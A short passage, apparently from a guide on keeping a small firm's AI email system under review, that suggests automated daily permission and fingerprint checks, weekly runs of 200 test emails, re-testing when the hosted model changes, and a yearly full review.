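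A small firm can reduce these costs by automating the simplest checks. A script can compare permissions and fingerprints every day and alert someone only when they differ from the approved list. The firm could run its 200 test emails weekly and again whenever the hosted model changed, and reserve an assessor's time for the events in the trigger table. It would still need a full review, perhaps once a year, to look for changes that its automatic checks weren't designed to find.
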